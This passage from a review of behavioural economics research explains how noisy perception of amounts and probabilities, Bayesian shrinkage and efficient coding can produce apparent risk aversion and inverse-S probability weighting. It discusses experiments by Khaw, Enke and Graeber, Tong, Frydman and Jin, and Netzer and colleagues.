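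Khaw and colleagues use a log-normal prior for convenience and suggest that this simplification may explain the flatter curve at $31.40, where the prizes ran up to $125.60. If subjects thought payments above $50 were rarer than a log-normal distribution implies, they would shrink their estimates of large prizes more strongly and turn down good gambles. That is a reasonable guess about people who know what campus experiments usually pay, but Khaw and colleagues chose the alternative prior after seeing the choices it had to explain, and a sufficiently flexible prior could fit many other patterns. For the subject who never gambled at $22.20, they suggest either a sceptical prior or a truly concave utility function, and we cannot tell from the choices which is right.

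The assumption that prizes and sure amounts share one prior has even larger consequences. Suppose instead that the agent learns the average prize M_x and the average sure amount M_c separately, with the same β for both. The α terms no longer cancel, and the same steps as before give

required premium = [M_c / (p·M_x)]^(ν²/σ²).

This extension is also a new derivation. If the gambles are fair on average, p·M_x equals M_c and the premium is 1, however noisy the agent's perception. If they are better than fair on average, the premium falls below 1 and the agent looks risk seeking. If all nine ratios were equally common in the experiment, the average prize was about 2.2 times the average sure amount, whereas a fair prize would have been 1.72 times that amount. With the pooled estimates of noise and prior, an agent that had learned these averages would require a premium of about 0.9, whereas the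 subjects required 1.27.

The noisy-perception account of this experiment therefore requires that subjects did not adjust to the two averages, even after hundreds of trials. Khaw and colleagues describe the common prior as a general expectation about the payments a laboratory might offer, which people could plausibly bring with them and be slow to revise. Their 2022 paper gives the sure amount its own prior, and the model then requires particular further assumptions for acceptance to depend only on the ratio X/C.

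## How noisy perception of probabilities produces probability weighting

When experimenters ask people to price gambles, people typically offer more than the expected value for a small chance of a prize and less than the expected value for a large one. For losses the attitudes reverse, and people pay extra to avoid a small chance of a loss but take risks to avoid a likely one. Prospect theory describes this fourfold pattern with probability weighting. Noisy perception of the probabilities can also produce it, in an agent that cares only about expected money. If only the perception of amounts were noisy, people would be most cautious about small chances of winning, because the required premium for a gamble over gains, (1/p)^(ν²/σ²), grows as the chance of winning, p, shrinks. With the noise and prior fitted to Mosteller and Nogee's subject, the premium is 1.05 for an even chance and 1.24 for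 a 5% chance.

### Compression towards a default

The simplest mechanism is an average. The agent mixes the stated probability p with a default d, the probability it would assume without thinking about the problem:

perceived probability = βp + (1 − β)d.

With a default of 50% and β = 0.8, the agent treats 5% as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14%, and 95% as 86%. The table shows how this agent values a chance of $100 if it perceives the prize exactly and wants as much money as possible on average.

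| Stated chance of $100 | Perceived chance | Certainty equivalent | Required premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | $14 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 30% | $30 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 50% | $50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 70% | $70 | 1.07 |
| 95% | 86% | $86 | 1.10 |

The agent looks risk seeking when a gain is unlikely and risk averse when it is likely. If the $100 is a loss, these attitudes reverse with the same numbers. The agent will pay up to $14 to remove a 5% chance of losing $100, so it will buy insurance that costs more than the expected loss of $5, but it will not pay $90 to escape a 95% chance of the same loss.

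Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, derive an average of this kind from Bayes' rule. Their agent does not know the best answer to a problem but receives a noisy signal of it, like the share of successes in N trials that each succeed with a probability equal to the best answer. If the agent's prior is a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the posterior mean gives the signal a weight of N/(N + K), where K is larger for a more concentrated prior. This weight equals σ²/(σ² + ν²), where ν² is the average variance of the noise, so it is the shrinkage weight β again, and the default is the prior mean. Enke and Graeber place the noise in the answer rather than in the probability, but the best answer equals the probability when a risk-neutral agent prices a chance of $1.

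The same average prices would result if the agent worked out the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise guessed at random, with guesses that average 50%. Enke and Graeber accept either interpretation. Their column *Cognitive uncertainty* illustrates the default with a remark by Barack Obama. When intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound at between 30% and 95%, Obama replied that it was 50:50, which Enke and Graeber take to mean "I don't know".

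A fixed β gives absurd results at the ends of the scale. The agent in the table would treat 0% as 10% and pay $10 for a ticket that cannot win. Weighting functions estimated from people's choices instead have an inverse-S shape. They start at 0, rise steeply, flatten in the middle, and rise steeply again to 1. A change from 0% to 5% therefore matters more to people than a change from 45% to 50%. For noise to produce this shape, the pull towards the middle has to fade near 0 and 1.

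### Why the inverse-S shape implies greatest precision near 0 and 1

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, work with a general model in which precision can vary along the scale. The agent receives a signal

m = F(p) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, ν²),

where F is any smooth increasing function. It then estimates the probability by the posterior mean. Where F is steep, two nearby probabilities produce clearly different signals, so perception is precise. The typical error, measured in units of probability, is s(p) = ν/F′(p), where F′ is the slope of F.

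Tong and colleagues prove that when the noise is small, the average error of the estimate has three parts. One is regression from the boundary, which occurs because an estimate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so estimates near these limits are pushed inwards. If the typical error were 5 percentage points everywhere and the agent considered all probabilities equally likely beforehand, it would on average give an impossible event a chance of about 4.5%.

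Estimates also move away from regions of high precision, an effect Tong and colleagues call likelihood repulsion. Suppose the agent's signal best matches 5%, and signals are noisier for higher probabilities. Then 8% is a more plausible source of the signal than 2%, because errors large enough to produce it are more common around 8%. The posterior mean therefore lies above 5%.

The remaining part is attraction to the prior. This is ordinary shrinkage towards the probabilities the agent expects to meet most often, and it is stronger where perception is less precise. Far from both ends, regression from the boundary disappears and the other two parts give

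average estimate − p ≈ d(s²)/dp + s² · d(log prior)/dp,

where the first term is the repulsion and the second is the attraction.

An inverse-S curve shows no error at 0 and 1, where regression from the boundary would be strongest, so regression cannot be the main source of the curve. Repulsion can produce the curve if s² rises as p moves up from 0, which raises low estimates, and falls as p approaches 1, which lowers high ones. The typical error must then be smallest at the two ends, so precision plotted against probability is U-shaped.

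This deduction ignores the prior, but a prior that favours middling probabilities would also raise low estimates and lower high ones. Only data can settle how much of the distortion comes from the prior. Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions in Noisy Inference*, defend the rival view that the distortion comes mainly from the limits at 0 and 1.

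The log odds of p, log[p/(1 − p)], are the best-known choice of F that makes precision U-shaped. On this scale, 5% and 10% are 0.75 apart, while 40% and 45% are only 0.20 apart, so the first pair is much easier to tell apart. The typical error is νp(1 − p), and with a flat prior the bias is approximately

2ν²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

This is zero at 0%, 50% and 100%, positive below 50% and negative above it, which matches the inverse-S shape. With ν = 0.4, the agent treats 5% as about 6%, 20% as about 23%, and 80% as about 77%.

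Tong and colleagues suggest that the log-odds scale may come from how people perceive numbers. If someone perceives the numbers of favourable and unfavourable cases each on a logarithmic scale, as in the dot experiments behind the model of noisy amounts, then the difference between the two logarithms is the log odds. Adding a small constant to each count keeps precision finite at probabilities of 0 and 1.

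Zhang, Ren and Maloney used the same scale in their 2020 bounded log-odds model, which Tong and colleagues regard as the most successful earlier account. The model converts a probability to log odds, cuts off values beyond an upper and a lower limit, and averages the result with a fixed anchor, which gets the most weight for probabilities near 50%. It then adds noise and converts back to a probability. The model's agent does not apply Bayes' rule to its noisy signal, but Tong and colleagues show that without the cut-offs, and with little noise, its average estimates match those of a Bayesian agent that perceives log odds and has a single-peaked prior.

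### Dot judgments, prices and choices

Tong and colleagues first tested whether people's precision is U-shaped by reanalysing experiments in which 86 people glanced at arrays of 200 to 600 black and white dots and clicked on a scale to report the percentage of one colour. They compared the bounded log-odds model with several Bayesian models, all of which allowed any smooth prior. One assumed equal precision everywhere, another assumed precision on a bounded log-odds scale, and the most flexible could fit any smooth pattern of precision.

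The most flexible model predicted the judgments best. The precision it recovered had sharp peaks near 0 and 1 for nearly everyone, although the model did not require this. The equal-precision model fitted badly near the ends of the scale. The Bayesian model with bounded log-odds precision did about as well as the flexible one, so the data support U-shaped precision but provide little evidence about the finer details of the shape.

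People's answers also varied less near 50% than on either side of it. The flexible models reproduce this dip with a prior that peaks sharply at 50%, whereas the bounded log-odds model predicts the most variation near the middle.

People who judge dots are uncertain about the proportion, whereas gambles in experiments usually come with printed percentages. Tong and colleagues therefore analyzed how 75 people, all of whom had also judged dots, priced gambles such as a 25% chance of $100. The experimenters narrowed down each price, or certainty equivalent, through a series of choices between the gamble and sure amounts. Tong and colleagues assumed a power function for the value of money and inferred a probability weight from each price. The flexible model again recovered U-shaped precision.

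The main score that Tong and colleagues use to compare the models is unreliable for these prices. It is meant to penalise each adjustable parameter, but in the published formula the penalty becomes a bonus when parameters outnumber observations. Tong and colleagues count 406 parameters in the flexible model, and each person gave only 330 or 165 prices. They also tested how well the models predicted trials left out of the fitting, which avoids this problem, and the flexible model still came first.

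The third dataset has 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people. Here too the flexible model recovered a U shape and predicted better than the standard formulas for the weighting function. This cannot show that the weights come from perception, because Tong and colleagues average the noisy estimates of each probability into a single weight before applying a logit choice rule. Someone who perceived every probability perfectly but preferred to weight it in the same way would choose each gamble with the same frequency.

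The prior is easier to test separately, because an experimenter can change which probabilities people see. Tong and colleagues recruited 26 people online for another dot task, in which the proportions clustered around two values, one on each side of 50%. Over at least 740 trials, people's estimates moved towards the nearer cluster, so the bias changed sign at each of the two peaks. The flexible model recovered a prior that also had two peaks, while its precision remained U-shaped. The bounded log-odds model could not reproduce the pattern because it has only one anchor. A model that concentrated precision on the most common proportions, as efficient coding would suggest, predicted that estimates would move away from the peaks.

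These people learned a complicated prior within one session. This fits poorly with the noisy-perception account of Khaw and colleagues' choices at six stake sizes, which requires that people did not learn separate averages for prizes and sure amounts over hundreds of trials. But the two tasks differ in many ways, and people may learn a prior more readily from dots than from dollar amounts. These data also don't show whether people who price gambles would adjust their probability weights if the printed percentages they saw had a two-peaked distribution.

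### Asking people how sure they are

If noise causes probability weighting, people with noisier perception should show more of it. Enke and Graeber tested this by asking people how unsure they were of their answers. In one experiment, 500 people recruited online priced gambles that paid between $15 and $25 with a chance of 1% to 99%. They then stated how certain they were that the gamble was worth within 50 cents of their price. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty, so someone who is 70% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%.

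People reported some uncertainty for 83% of their prices. When they priced the same gamble twice, their two reports of uncertainty had a correlation of 0.70. Their two prices tended to differ more when they reported more uncertainty, but this correlation was only 0.27. Reported uncertainty is therefore stable but fairly weakly related to the randomness of people's answers.

Uncertainty predicts probability weighting much more clearly. Enke and Graeber expressed each price as a percentage of the prize and fitted straight lines relating price to probability. The price rises by 0.73 points for each point of probability at zero uncertainty, but by about 0.40 points at 50% uncertainty. As uncertainty increases from zero to 50%, the fitted price of a 5% chance rises from 23% to 34% of the prize, and that of a 95% chance falls from 89% to 70%. The two lines cross at a probability of about 37%, close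 to the default of about 40% that Enke and Graeber estimate with a separate method.

Uncertainty was also lower for probabilities near 0% and 100% than for those near 50%. This difference makes people more responsive to changes near the ends of the scale, which helps explain why the weighting function is curved. The pattern also agrees with the U-shaped precision in Tong and colleagues' model.

A correlation between uncertainty and weighting could arise because some people are careless about both questions. Enke and Graeber therefore made the gambles harder to evaluate. They showed some participants probabilities as arithmetic problems, such as a (7 × 6/2 − 11)% chance of $20 instead of a 10% chance. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 45%, and prices moved further towards the middle. In an earlier experiment with 700 people, the computer drew the probability at random from within 5 percentage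 points of a stated value. The overall chance of winning stayed the same, but cognitive uncertainty rose by 23%, and prices again became less sensitive to the probability, for both gains and losses.

Similar compression appeared in a task that did not ask people to value a gamble. Participants saw balls drawn from one of two bags with known contents and estimated the probability that the computer had picked bag A. As participants' uncertainty rose from 0 to 50%, the slope of their estimates against the correct answers fell from 0.71 to about 0.50. Uncertain people also gave answers closer to 50% when forecasting stock returns.

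Enke and Graeber conclude that apparent preferences about probabilities are responses to noise, but how much noise explains depends on whether we use medians or averages. Among people who claimed to be certain, the median price was close to the expected value, which suggests almost no weighting. The slope based on averages was 0.73, well below 1, so a good deal of compression remains in this group. A few careless answers, noise that people are unaware of, or a real preference could produce this gap.

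The question about certainty is also deliberately broad. Someone may be unsure of a price because the probability is hard to grasp, because multiplying is hard, or because they do not know how much they like the gamble. The last reason concerns preference, not perception. Moving from 0 to 50% uncertainty raises prices by about 7.5% of the prize for chances below 50% and lowers them by about 13% for chances of 50% or more. Either a default below 50% or a dislike of options that are hard to value would explain the difference in size.

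### When the stakes change as well

Enke and Graeber kept the prizes within a narrow range, so the expected value of a gamble depended almost entirely on its probability. As with the choices at six stake sizes, an imprecise memory of the expected value could explain the results as well as noisy perception of the probability could. Khaw and colleagues varied the probability and the prize independently in their experiment with 28 bidders, which makes it possible to tell the two sources of noise apart. The probabilities ranged from 5% to 95% and the amounts from $5.55 to $22.20, as gains and as losses. Each person saw every gamble in their set eight times, in random order, and used a slider to bid for it or, if it was a loss, for protection from it.

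The bids show the fourfold pattern at every stake size. For gains, people typically bid more than the expected value when the chance was 10% or less, and less than the expected value when it was 30% or more. At a 20% chance, they bid more than the expected value for small prizes and less for large ones. For losses at 20%, people looked risk averse when the stakes were small and risk seeking when they were large.

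For each probability, the points fall close to a straight line on logarithmic scales:

average of log(bid / expected value) = a_p + b_p log X,

where X is the size of the gain or loss. The slope b_p is zero or negative but never below −1, and it is most negative for the smallest probabilities. Gains and losses have nearly the same lines.

Khaw and colleagues derive this relation for an agent that perceives amounts on a logarithmic scale and probabilities on a log-odds scale, and bids to make as much money as possible. Leaving aside a constant correction for noise in the bidding, its typical bid is

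(estimate of p) × M^(1−β) × X^β,

where M is the average amount it expects and β is the shrinkage weight for amounts. The first factor produces the fourfold pattern. The others make the bid grow more slowly than the prize, which gives b_p = β − 1. If β is 0.8, quadrupling the prize multiplies the bid by 4^0.8, or about 3, and the bid falls by 24% relative to the expected value.

To explain why the slope is steepest for long shots, Khaw and colleagues assume that perceiving an amount precisely takes effort. The effort is less worthwhile when the agent is unlikely to receive the amount, so the agent perceives it with more noise and β is smaller. The same assumption helps explain why repeated bids for the same gamble varied most when the probability was small.

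Their full model has three free parameters, which govern noise in the probability, in the prize and in the choice of a bid. They removed each kind of noise separately and used Bayes factors to compare the fits. The data favor the full model over a version without noise in the probability by more than 10¹⁶⁶ to 1, over one without noise in the bid by about 10¹⁷ to 1, and over one without noise in the prize by only 21 to 1. They also favor it by more than 10¹⁵⁶ to 1 over a model in which people calculate the expected value exactly and then remember it imprecisely. That model ties the effect of the probability to the effect of the prize, but people's bids responded to the two quite differently.

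The evidence that risk attitudes change with the stakes is weaker. Khaw and colleagues also fitted statistical descriptions of the bids that assume no theory of how people form them. The bids favor, by about 50 to 1, a description in which the stakes matter only for probabilities below 30% over one in which they never matter. That is respectable evidence from 28 students, but the largest prize was only four times the smallest.

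Khaw and colleagues also fitted several versions of prospect theory. The best version combines a logarithmic value function, which lets the stakes matter, with a flexible weighting function, but the noisy-perception model still beats it by about 17 billion to 1. Part of this advantage may arise because, when fitting prospect theory, they gave every gamble a random error of the same percentage size, while the actual bids varied more for unlikely prizes. A version with larger errors for unlikely prizes might narrow the gap.

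### Weighting as a preference

On the preference account, people understand what a 5% chance is and choose to give it extra weight. A lottery buyer may value the hope of winning, and an insurance buyer may think it worth paying extra to remove a worry. Neither has made a mistake, and more precise information would not change their minds. Enke and Graeber note that leading reviews mostly describe weighting with fixed parameters, which some researchers intend partly as measures of preference.

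A fixed preference does not explain why people weight a 10% chance more heavily when it is written as a sum. Nor does a dislike of complicated gambles, which should lower the prices people put on all of them, because the harder format lowered prices for likely prizes but raised them for unlikely ones. The preference account also needs a separate explanation for the similar errors people make when judging proportions of dots or of balls in a bag. People may misjudge proportions and independently have a taste for long shots, but then the resemblance between the two is a coincidence. Researchers have found similar distortions even when the risk is removed from the gambles.

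People's apparent taste for long shots also depends on how they are asked. Khaw and colleagues cite several studies in which people overpaid for long shots when they stated a price but did not favour them in a direct choice against a sure amount. Stable preferences should give the same ranking either way. The noisy account predicts the difference because the agent shrinks its estimate of a sure amount towards the experiment's typical amounts only when the experimenter offers it. A sure amount that matches a long shot's expected value is small compared with the others in the experiment, so shrinkage makes it look larger and more attractive.

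Practice and fatigue also seem to change the weights. Khaw and colleagues point to experiments in which people stopped overweighting rare outcomes when they learned the odds from repeated choices with feedback. This does not clearly count against the preference account, because a rare outcome often does not occur in a short run of choices, and people who have never seen it have good reason to ignore it. In the bidding experiment, the subjects who priced 640 gambles had noisier perception and stronger biases than those who priced 400. Fatigue would explain this, but the two groups also saw different sets of probabilities.

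Oprea and Woodford (2026) review the wider evidence in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* and argue that imprecise representation explains why biases, random choices and subjective uncertainty occur together. Each could have its own cause, but a theory of preferences alone gives no reason to expect all three.

The weakest point of the perception account is the default. Enke and Graeber do not have a theory of what determines it, and if the default can be set freely, the account can fit many patterns. They tested the idea that people start from equal odds for every possible outcome, which predicts that the default falls when there are more outcomes. They increased the number of outcomes from 2 to 10 without changing anything relevant to the right answer, and the results were mixed. The account also requires assuming, as it does for amounts, that people who read an exact "5%" decide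 by an approximate sense of its size, which makes the noise hard to observe independently of the choices.

Errors other than noise may also contribute to probability weighting. In *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function*, Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020) argue that people sort events into those that will not happen, those that might and those that will. A change in probability matters more when it moves an event into a different category, which makes the weighting function steep at its ends. They also report that people's categories vary with the setting, for instance when people read words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and that the resulting curves depart from a smooth inverse-S. *Noise and Bias*, a working paper on errors in economic decisions, combines the two ideas in a model where people sometimes estimate values imprecisely and sometimes follow a simple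 shortcut. In such a model, reducing the noise would remove only part of the weighting, and the rest would reflect neither imprecise perception nor a preference.

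## Where the prior and the precision come from

The accounts so far take the prior and the encoding noise as given. Under the efficient coding hypothesis, the brain allocates its limited precision to the magnitudes it encounters most often, so the prior determines where the noise is small. If so, an agent's apparent attitude to risk should change when the payoffs it usually encounters change, even if its utility function does not.

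### Limited precision as an optimisation problem

*Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (Frydman and Jin, 2020) adapts a model by Heng, Woodford and Polanía. The agent perceives an amount X through n simple units, called neurons. Each unit independently produces a 1 with probability θ(X) and otherwise a 0, and the signal R is the number of 1s. With very many units, the share of 1s would reveal X almost exactly, but with ten, the same amount produces different signals on different occasions.

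The agent cannot change n, but it can choose the function θ. It picks the one that maximises the mutual information between the amount and the signal,

I(X; R) = H(R) − H(R | X),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A good code therefore produces signals that differ widely between amounts but vary little when the amount stays the same. When n is large, the best choice is

θ(X) = sin²(πF(X)/2),

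where F(X) is the prior probability of an amount no larger than X.

Since θ climbs from 0 to 1 only once over the whole range, it can be steep in one place only if it is flatter elsewhere. Two nearby amounts are easy to tell apart where θ is steep, and the formula makes it steep where amounts are common. For this code the typical error is about

1 / (π √n f(X)),

where f is the prior density. The agent perceives an amount that is twice as common with half the error.

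The rule also suggests where a logarithmic scale could come from. If larger amounts are rarer, with f(X) proportional to 1/X, the typical error is proportional to X, as in Weber's law. Frydman and Jin cite evidence that larger numbers appear less often in written text.

An agent could instead maximise its chance of picking the better option, or its expected winnings, and each goal generally requires a different code. Frydman and Jin prove that all three goals lead to the same code when the prize X and the sure amount C are independent, and pX and C have the same uniform distribution. They designed their first experiment to meet these conditions.

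### The same gamble after a narrow and a wide range

Suppose an agent with ten units chooses between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $22. If it is used to prizes between $16 and $24 and sure amounts between $8 and $12, its typical error is about $0.80 for the prize and $0.40 for the sure amount, and it takes the gamble about 96% of the time. If it is used to prizes between $8 and $32 and sure amounts between $4 and $16, both errors are three times as large, and it takes the same gamble only about 72% of the time. It also takes bad gambles more often. For a 50% chance of $18, the rate rises from 4% to 28%.

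The wider range makes this agent less consistent but not more cautious. Tripling the range triples both the spread of the prior, σ, and the encoding noise, ν, so the shrinkage weight β stays the same. If the noise were fixed, a wider prior would reduce shrinkage.

Frydman and Jin tested the prediction on 150 students at the University of Southern California, using these two pairs of ranges. In each condition, every student made 300 choices, in random order, between a sure amount and an even chance of a prize. Nobody told them the ranges. Both conditions had an average prize of $20 and an average sure amount of $10, and 30 of the choices were the same in both.

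In each student's first condition, adding a dollar to the sure amount in these identical choices raised the probability of choosing it by 18.6 percentage points after the narrow range and 13.7 points after the wide one. Students also decided faster in the narrow condition, taking 1.97 seconds on average compared with 2.20 in the wide condition. Frydman and Jin excluded choices made in under half a second, a rule they had not preregistered, but the difference remains with a much looser cut-off.

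The students gambled 45.8% of the time in their first condition. An efficient coder that wants only money would gamble half the time, because half the prize and the sure amount have the same distribution. Efficient coding therefore explains the change in consistency but not why the students gambled less than half the time.

The same students then did a task without gambles, in which they saw a two-digit number and said whether it was above or below 65. They earned more for being fast and accurate. The numbers ran from 56 to 74 in one condition and from 31 to 99 in the other. For numbers between 56 and 74, accuracy was 95.0% in the narrow condition and 92.3% in the wide one, and responses were again faster in the narrow condition. Students whose choices between gambles were noisier tended to be noisier here too, but the rank correlation was only 0.30. Some of the noise in risky choice may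 therefore come from reading numbers, though most of the variation between people has other sources. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford (2021) report a related effect they call outlier blindness, in which people perceive outcomes poorly when they expect them to be rare.

### Learning the range or remembering the last trial

Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, reanalysed the choices and disputed that the students had learned anything about the ranges. Learning should have made the students more sensitive to the amounts with practice, but they found no such increase in any of the many stretches of trials they examined. They then accounted for how much the amounts had changed since the previous trial. Students were less sensitive after larger changes, and with this effect included, the difference in sensitivity between the two ranges was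 no longer statistically significant. Amounts change more between trials when the range is wide, so an effect of the previous trial alone could look like adaptation to the range.

The lack of growth is weaker evidence if people adapt very quickly. In a 2018 draft, Frydman and Jin reported that sensitivity to extreme payoffs changed within about five trials of a switch to the wide range. An agent that learns its prior from the last few trials would behave much like one distracted by the last trial, and the data may not distinguish them. Under either explanation, what people had just seen affected how they chose. A similar dispute arose over how people reproduce sizes they have just seen. Crawford (2019) argued that a reanalysis that favoured recent trials as the explanation had missed a real effect of the long-run average.

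The second experiment in the published version, *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), tested whether the payoff distribution also changes how much risk people take. Two hundred people chose online between a sure amount between $1 and $4 and a 50% chance of a prize between $2 and $8. In one condition 98% of the prizes were above $4.50, and in the other 98% were below $5.50. The sure amounts followed the same pattern at half the size. The test choices offered $2.70 for certain or a 50% chance of a prize between $7.13 and $7.99. Someone used to small prizes should perceive these large ones poorly and underestimate them.

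People accepted the test gambles about 69% of the time when small prizes were common and 7.5 percentage points more often when large prizes were common. This difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than full adaptation would produce. Under the model's formulas, a fully adapted agent with ten units would accept about 53% of the time when small prizes are common and nearly 100% of the time when large prizes are.

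Hertel and colleagues raise two objections to this experiment. The first is that people were less sensitive to differences between large prizes when those prizes were common, although efficient coding should make such differences easier to see. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that already accepts nearly every gamble has little room to respond to a larger prize. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that acceptance rates did not clearly differ between the two conditions when only the first condition each person faced was counted. The rates were 76.9% and 75.0%, too close to tell apart. When Hertel and colleagues included the people and trials that Frydman and Jin had excluded, acceptance was lower when large prizes were common. The evidence that the payoff distribution changes people's consistency is therefore better than the evidence that it changes how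 much risk they take.

The theory is also less clear about the direction of bias than about precision. Except near the ends of a range, this code should push estimates away from common values, because the repulsion in Tong and colleagues' formula is twice as strong as the attraction. But people's estimates in their dot task moved towards common values. Frydman and Jin predict a pull towards common values because their test concerns rare amounts close to the end of a range, where a noisy estimate can err mainly inwards.

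### Probability weights that move with experience

The same code applies to probabilities. If someone mostly sees probabilities near 50%, the code should distinguish 47% from 53% well but 11% from 19% poorly, and the weighting function should be steep in the middle and flat near the ends. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, tested this with 750 people recruited online, who used a slider to price chances of winning $25. The first 30 gambles set up the prior, and the next six tested its effect. Within each comparison, the test gambles were the same and only the earlier probabilities differed.

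For test probabilities between 38% and 62%, each additional percentage point added about $0.30 to the price if people had previously seen middling probabilities, and $0.18 if they had seen extreme ones. The fair increase is $0.25, so the first group overreacted to probability and the second underreacted. No single weighting function can describe both groups. The effect was also strong between 11% and 31%, where each point added about $0.15 after low probabilities and $0.05 after middling ones. Between 69% and 89%, the difference was in the predicted direction but small and not statistically significant.

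Frydman and Jin also measured the prior directly, which earlier tests of efficient coding had not done. Before the first gamble and again after the fifteenth, they asked people how likely the next probability was to fall in each tenth of the scale. The groups' answers were similar the first time but clearly different the second. Within each group, people who thought a range of probabilities was more likely also responded more to changes within it. This is better evidence of learning than a comparison of conditions alone, although people weren't paid for accurate answers.

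Frydman and Jin analysed only 532 of the 750 people. They excluded 135 for failing to slow down at a surprising final gamble. This exclusion could have selected the people who had adapted most, but Frydman and Jin report that the result does not depend on it. They note that the data are also consistent with decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge a probability by comparing it with others they remember. Its predictions are close to those of efficient coding.

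Efficient coding gives a more convincing explanation of how the weighting curve moves than of its usual inverse-S shape. In an April 2023 version of the paper, Frydman and Jin show that this shape appears when the agent expects extreme probabilities more often than middling ones. But people's stated expectations before the first gamble put more weight on middling probabilities. Those answers served mainly as practice with an unfamiliar question, so they may be a poor guide to long-run expectations. If they are accurate, the usual shape must have some other cause.

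### Averaging first and decoding afterwards

In all of these models the agent becomes risk neutral as the noise disappears. *Endogenous Risk Attitudes* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that wants only the highest average reward but can look risk averse even when noise is negligible, because it makes mistakes when combining what it has perceived.

The agent collects many signals about a gamble, from memory, from other people or from a description. Each signal concerns one possible outcome r and equals m(r) plus random noise, where m is an increasing function called the encoding function. The agent averages all the signals and then inverts the code, asking which single reward would have produced that average. With many signals the noise averages out, and the estimate approaches

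m⁻¹(π₁m(r₁) + π₂m(r₂) + …),

where πᵢ is the share of signals about outcome i. This is exactly the certainty equivalent of an agent that has m as its utility function and treats the shares πᵢ as probabilities.

An agent that encodes payoffs as logarithms and averages them will undervalue a 50-50 gamble on 10 or 160. The logarithms are about 2.30 and 5.08, and their average, 3.69, is the logarithm of 40. The agent therefore values the gamble at 40, although its mean is 85, so its required premium is about 2.1 (85/40). Collecting more signals does not close this gap, because it comes from averaging the logarithms. If the agent thinks of the bad outcome twice as often as the good one, its estimate drops to about 25.

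Netzer and colleagues compare this agent to an engineer who reads a needle on a meter with a non-linear scale. The needle trembles because the input varies, but the engineer believes the input is constant and attributes the trembling to the instrument. She averages the needle's positions and converts the average back into an input. If she knew the input varied, she would convert each position separately and average the results.

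The correct procedure restores neutrality in the same way. An agent that knows the gamble has two outcomes keeps their signals separate. It averages and inverts each set to recover 10 and 160, then weights these by their true probabilities to get 85. Because the agent undoes the curvature of the code before combining the outcomes, the curvature no longer biases the estimate. Sampling one outcome more than the other only makes the estimate of that outcome more precise.

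Between these extremes, an agent may understand part of a risk. Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) prove in *Risk Perception* that such an agent is risk neutral about the distinctions it draws, but treats the encoding function as its utility function within each group of outcomes it lumps together. Suppose a gamble pays 85 with probability one half, and 10 or 160 with probability one quarter each. The true mean is again 85. An agent that distinguishes 85 from the other two outcomes but lumps those two together values them jointly at 40 and the whole gamble at 62.5. An agent that lumps all three together values the gamble at about 58.

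People might lump outcomes together because they are unaware of a risk, because a seller has assured them there is none, or to save effort. Netzer and colleagues give the example of an investor who knows a firm's profit depends on interest rates but overlooks its exposure to exchange rates. The theory predicts that people become closer to risk neutral as they learn from experience which distinctions matter, and the paper cites experiments in which this happened.

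It also has a version in which the agent expects some risk but thinks large risks unlikely. For a small gamble, the bias in its estimate equals the risk premium of an agent with utility function m, multiplied by

(1 + 4z)/(1 + z)².

Here z increases with the number of signals and with the amount of risk the agent expects. As z grows, the factor first rises from 1 to 4/3, at z = 1/2, then falls, returning to 1 at z = 2 and approaching zero in the limit, where the agent becomes risk neutral. More signals or more expected risk can therefore strengthen apparent risk aversion before weakening it. Netzer and colleagues use the eventual decline to explain why time pressure might strengthen risk attitudes. They cite one experiment that found this and another that found no increase in risk aversion.

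The theory also has to explain why the encoding function would be curved. Netzer and colleagues suggest that it evolved when agents understood the risks they faced, so the curvature did no harm. They show that the best encoding function is then S-shaped for a wide range of environments, steep around typical rewards and flat at the extremes. Such an agent should also sample unlikely outcomes disproportionately often relative to their probabilities. Precision matters only when a gamble and its alternative are nearly equal in value. An extreme reward with a high probability usually makes the choice obvious, so in close decisions the extreme rewards tend to be the unlikely ones. The encoding function represents those rewards poorly, and extra sampling compensates. If the agent later lumps outcomes together, the S-shaped encoding and the oversampling produce behavior that resembles prospect theory.

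### A curve that may describe the environment

An economist who estimates a utility function for this kind of agent recovers its encoding function. If the code has adapted to the agent's surroundings, the estimated utility curve reflects those surroundings. Netzer and colleagues report Robson's 2001 result that, for choices between guaranteed rewards, the code that leads to the fewest mistakes is the cumulative distribution of the rewards the agent encounters. The table applies this code to the gamble on 10 or 160, for an agent that averages before decoding. This combination is the report's own and appears in neither paper.

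| Rewards the agent usually meets, from 10 to 160 | Apparent utility function | Certainty equivalent | Required premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer in proportion to their size | Logarithmic | 40 | 2.1 |
| Equally common at every size | Straight line | 85 | 1.0 |
| More common in proportion to their size | Square | 113 | 0.75 |

The agent has the same preferences in every row, yet its choices would look risk averse, risk neutral or risk seeking depending on the row. A curve fitted in one setting would mispredict its choices in another, and more data from the first setting would not reveal the problem. How much this matters for people depends on how fast their codes adapt. Frydman and Jin's results suggest that some adaptation happens within minutes, while Netzer and colleagues think the broad S-shape may be inherited and fixed.

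A defender of the preference account can reply that values may depend on the environment, through a reference point like the one in prospect theory. In a 2007 theory by Kőszegi and Rabin, the reference point is what people expected to receive, so someone used to large prizes may be disappointed by a small one. Their choices would then change with recent payoffs, and the fitted curve would correctly describe what they want in each setting.

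Frydman and Jin's first experiment rules out the simplest version of this reply. The average prize and the average sure amount were the same in both conditions, so a reference point at the average would not have moved. But a reference that includes the whole range of expected payoffs would have changed, and could have changed people's choices.

The number-comparison task is stronger evidence for the perceptual explanation, because judging whether 62 is below 65 doesn't depend on how people feel about money. It shows that exposure changes how well people read numbers, but not that this causes all of the change in their choices between gambles.

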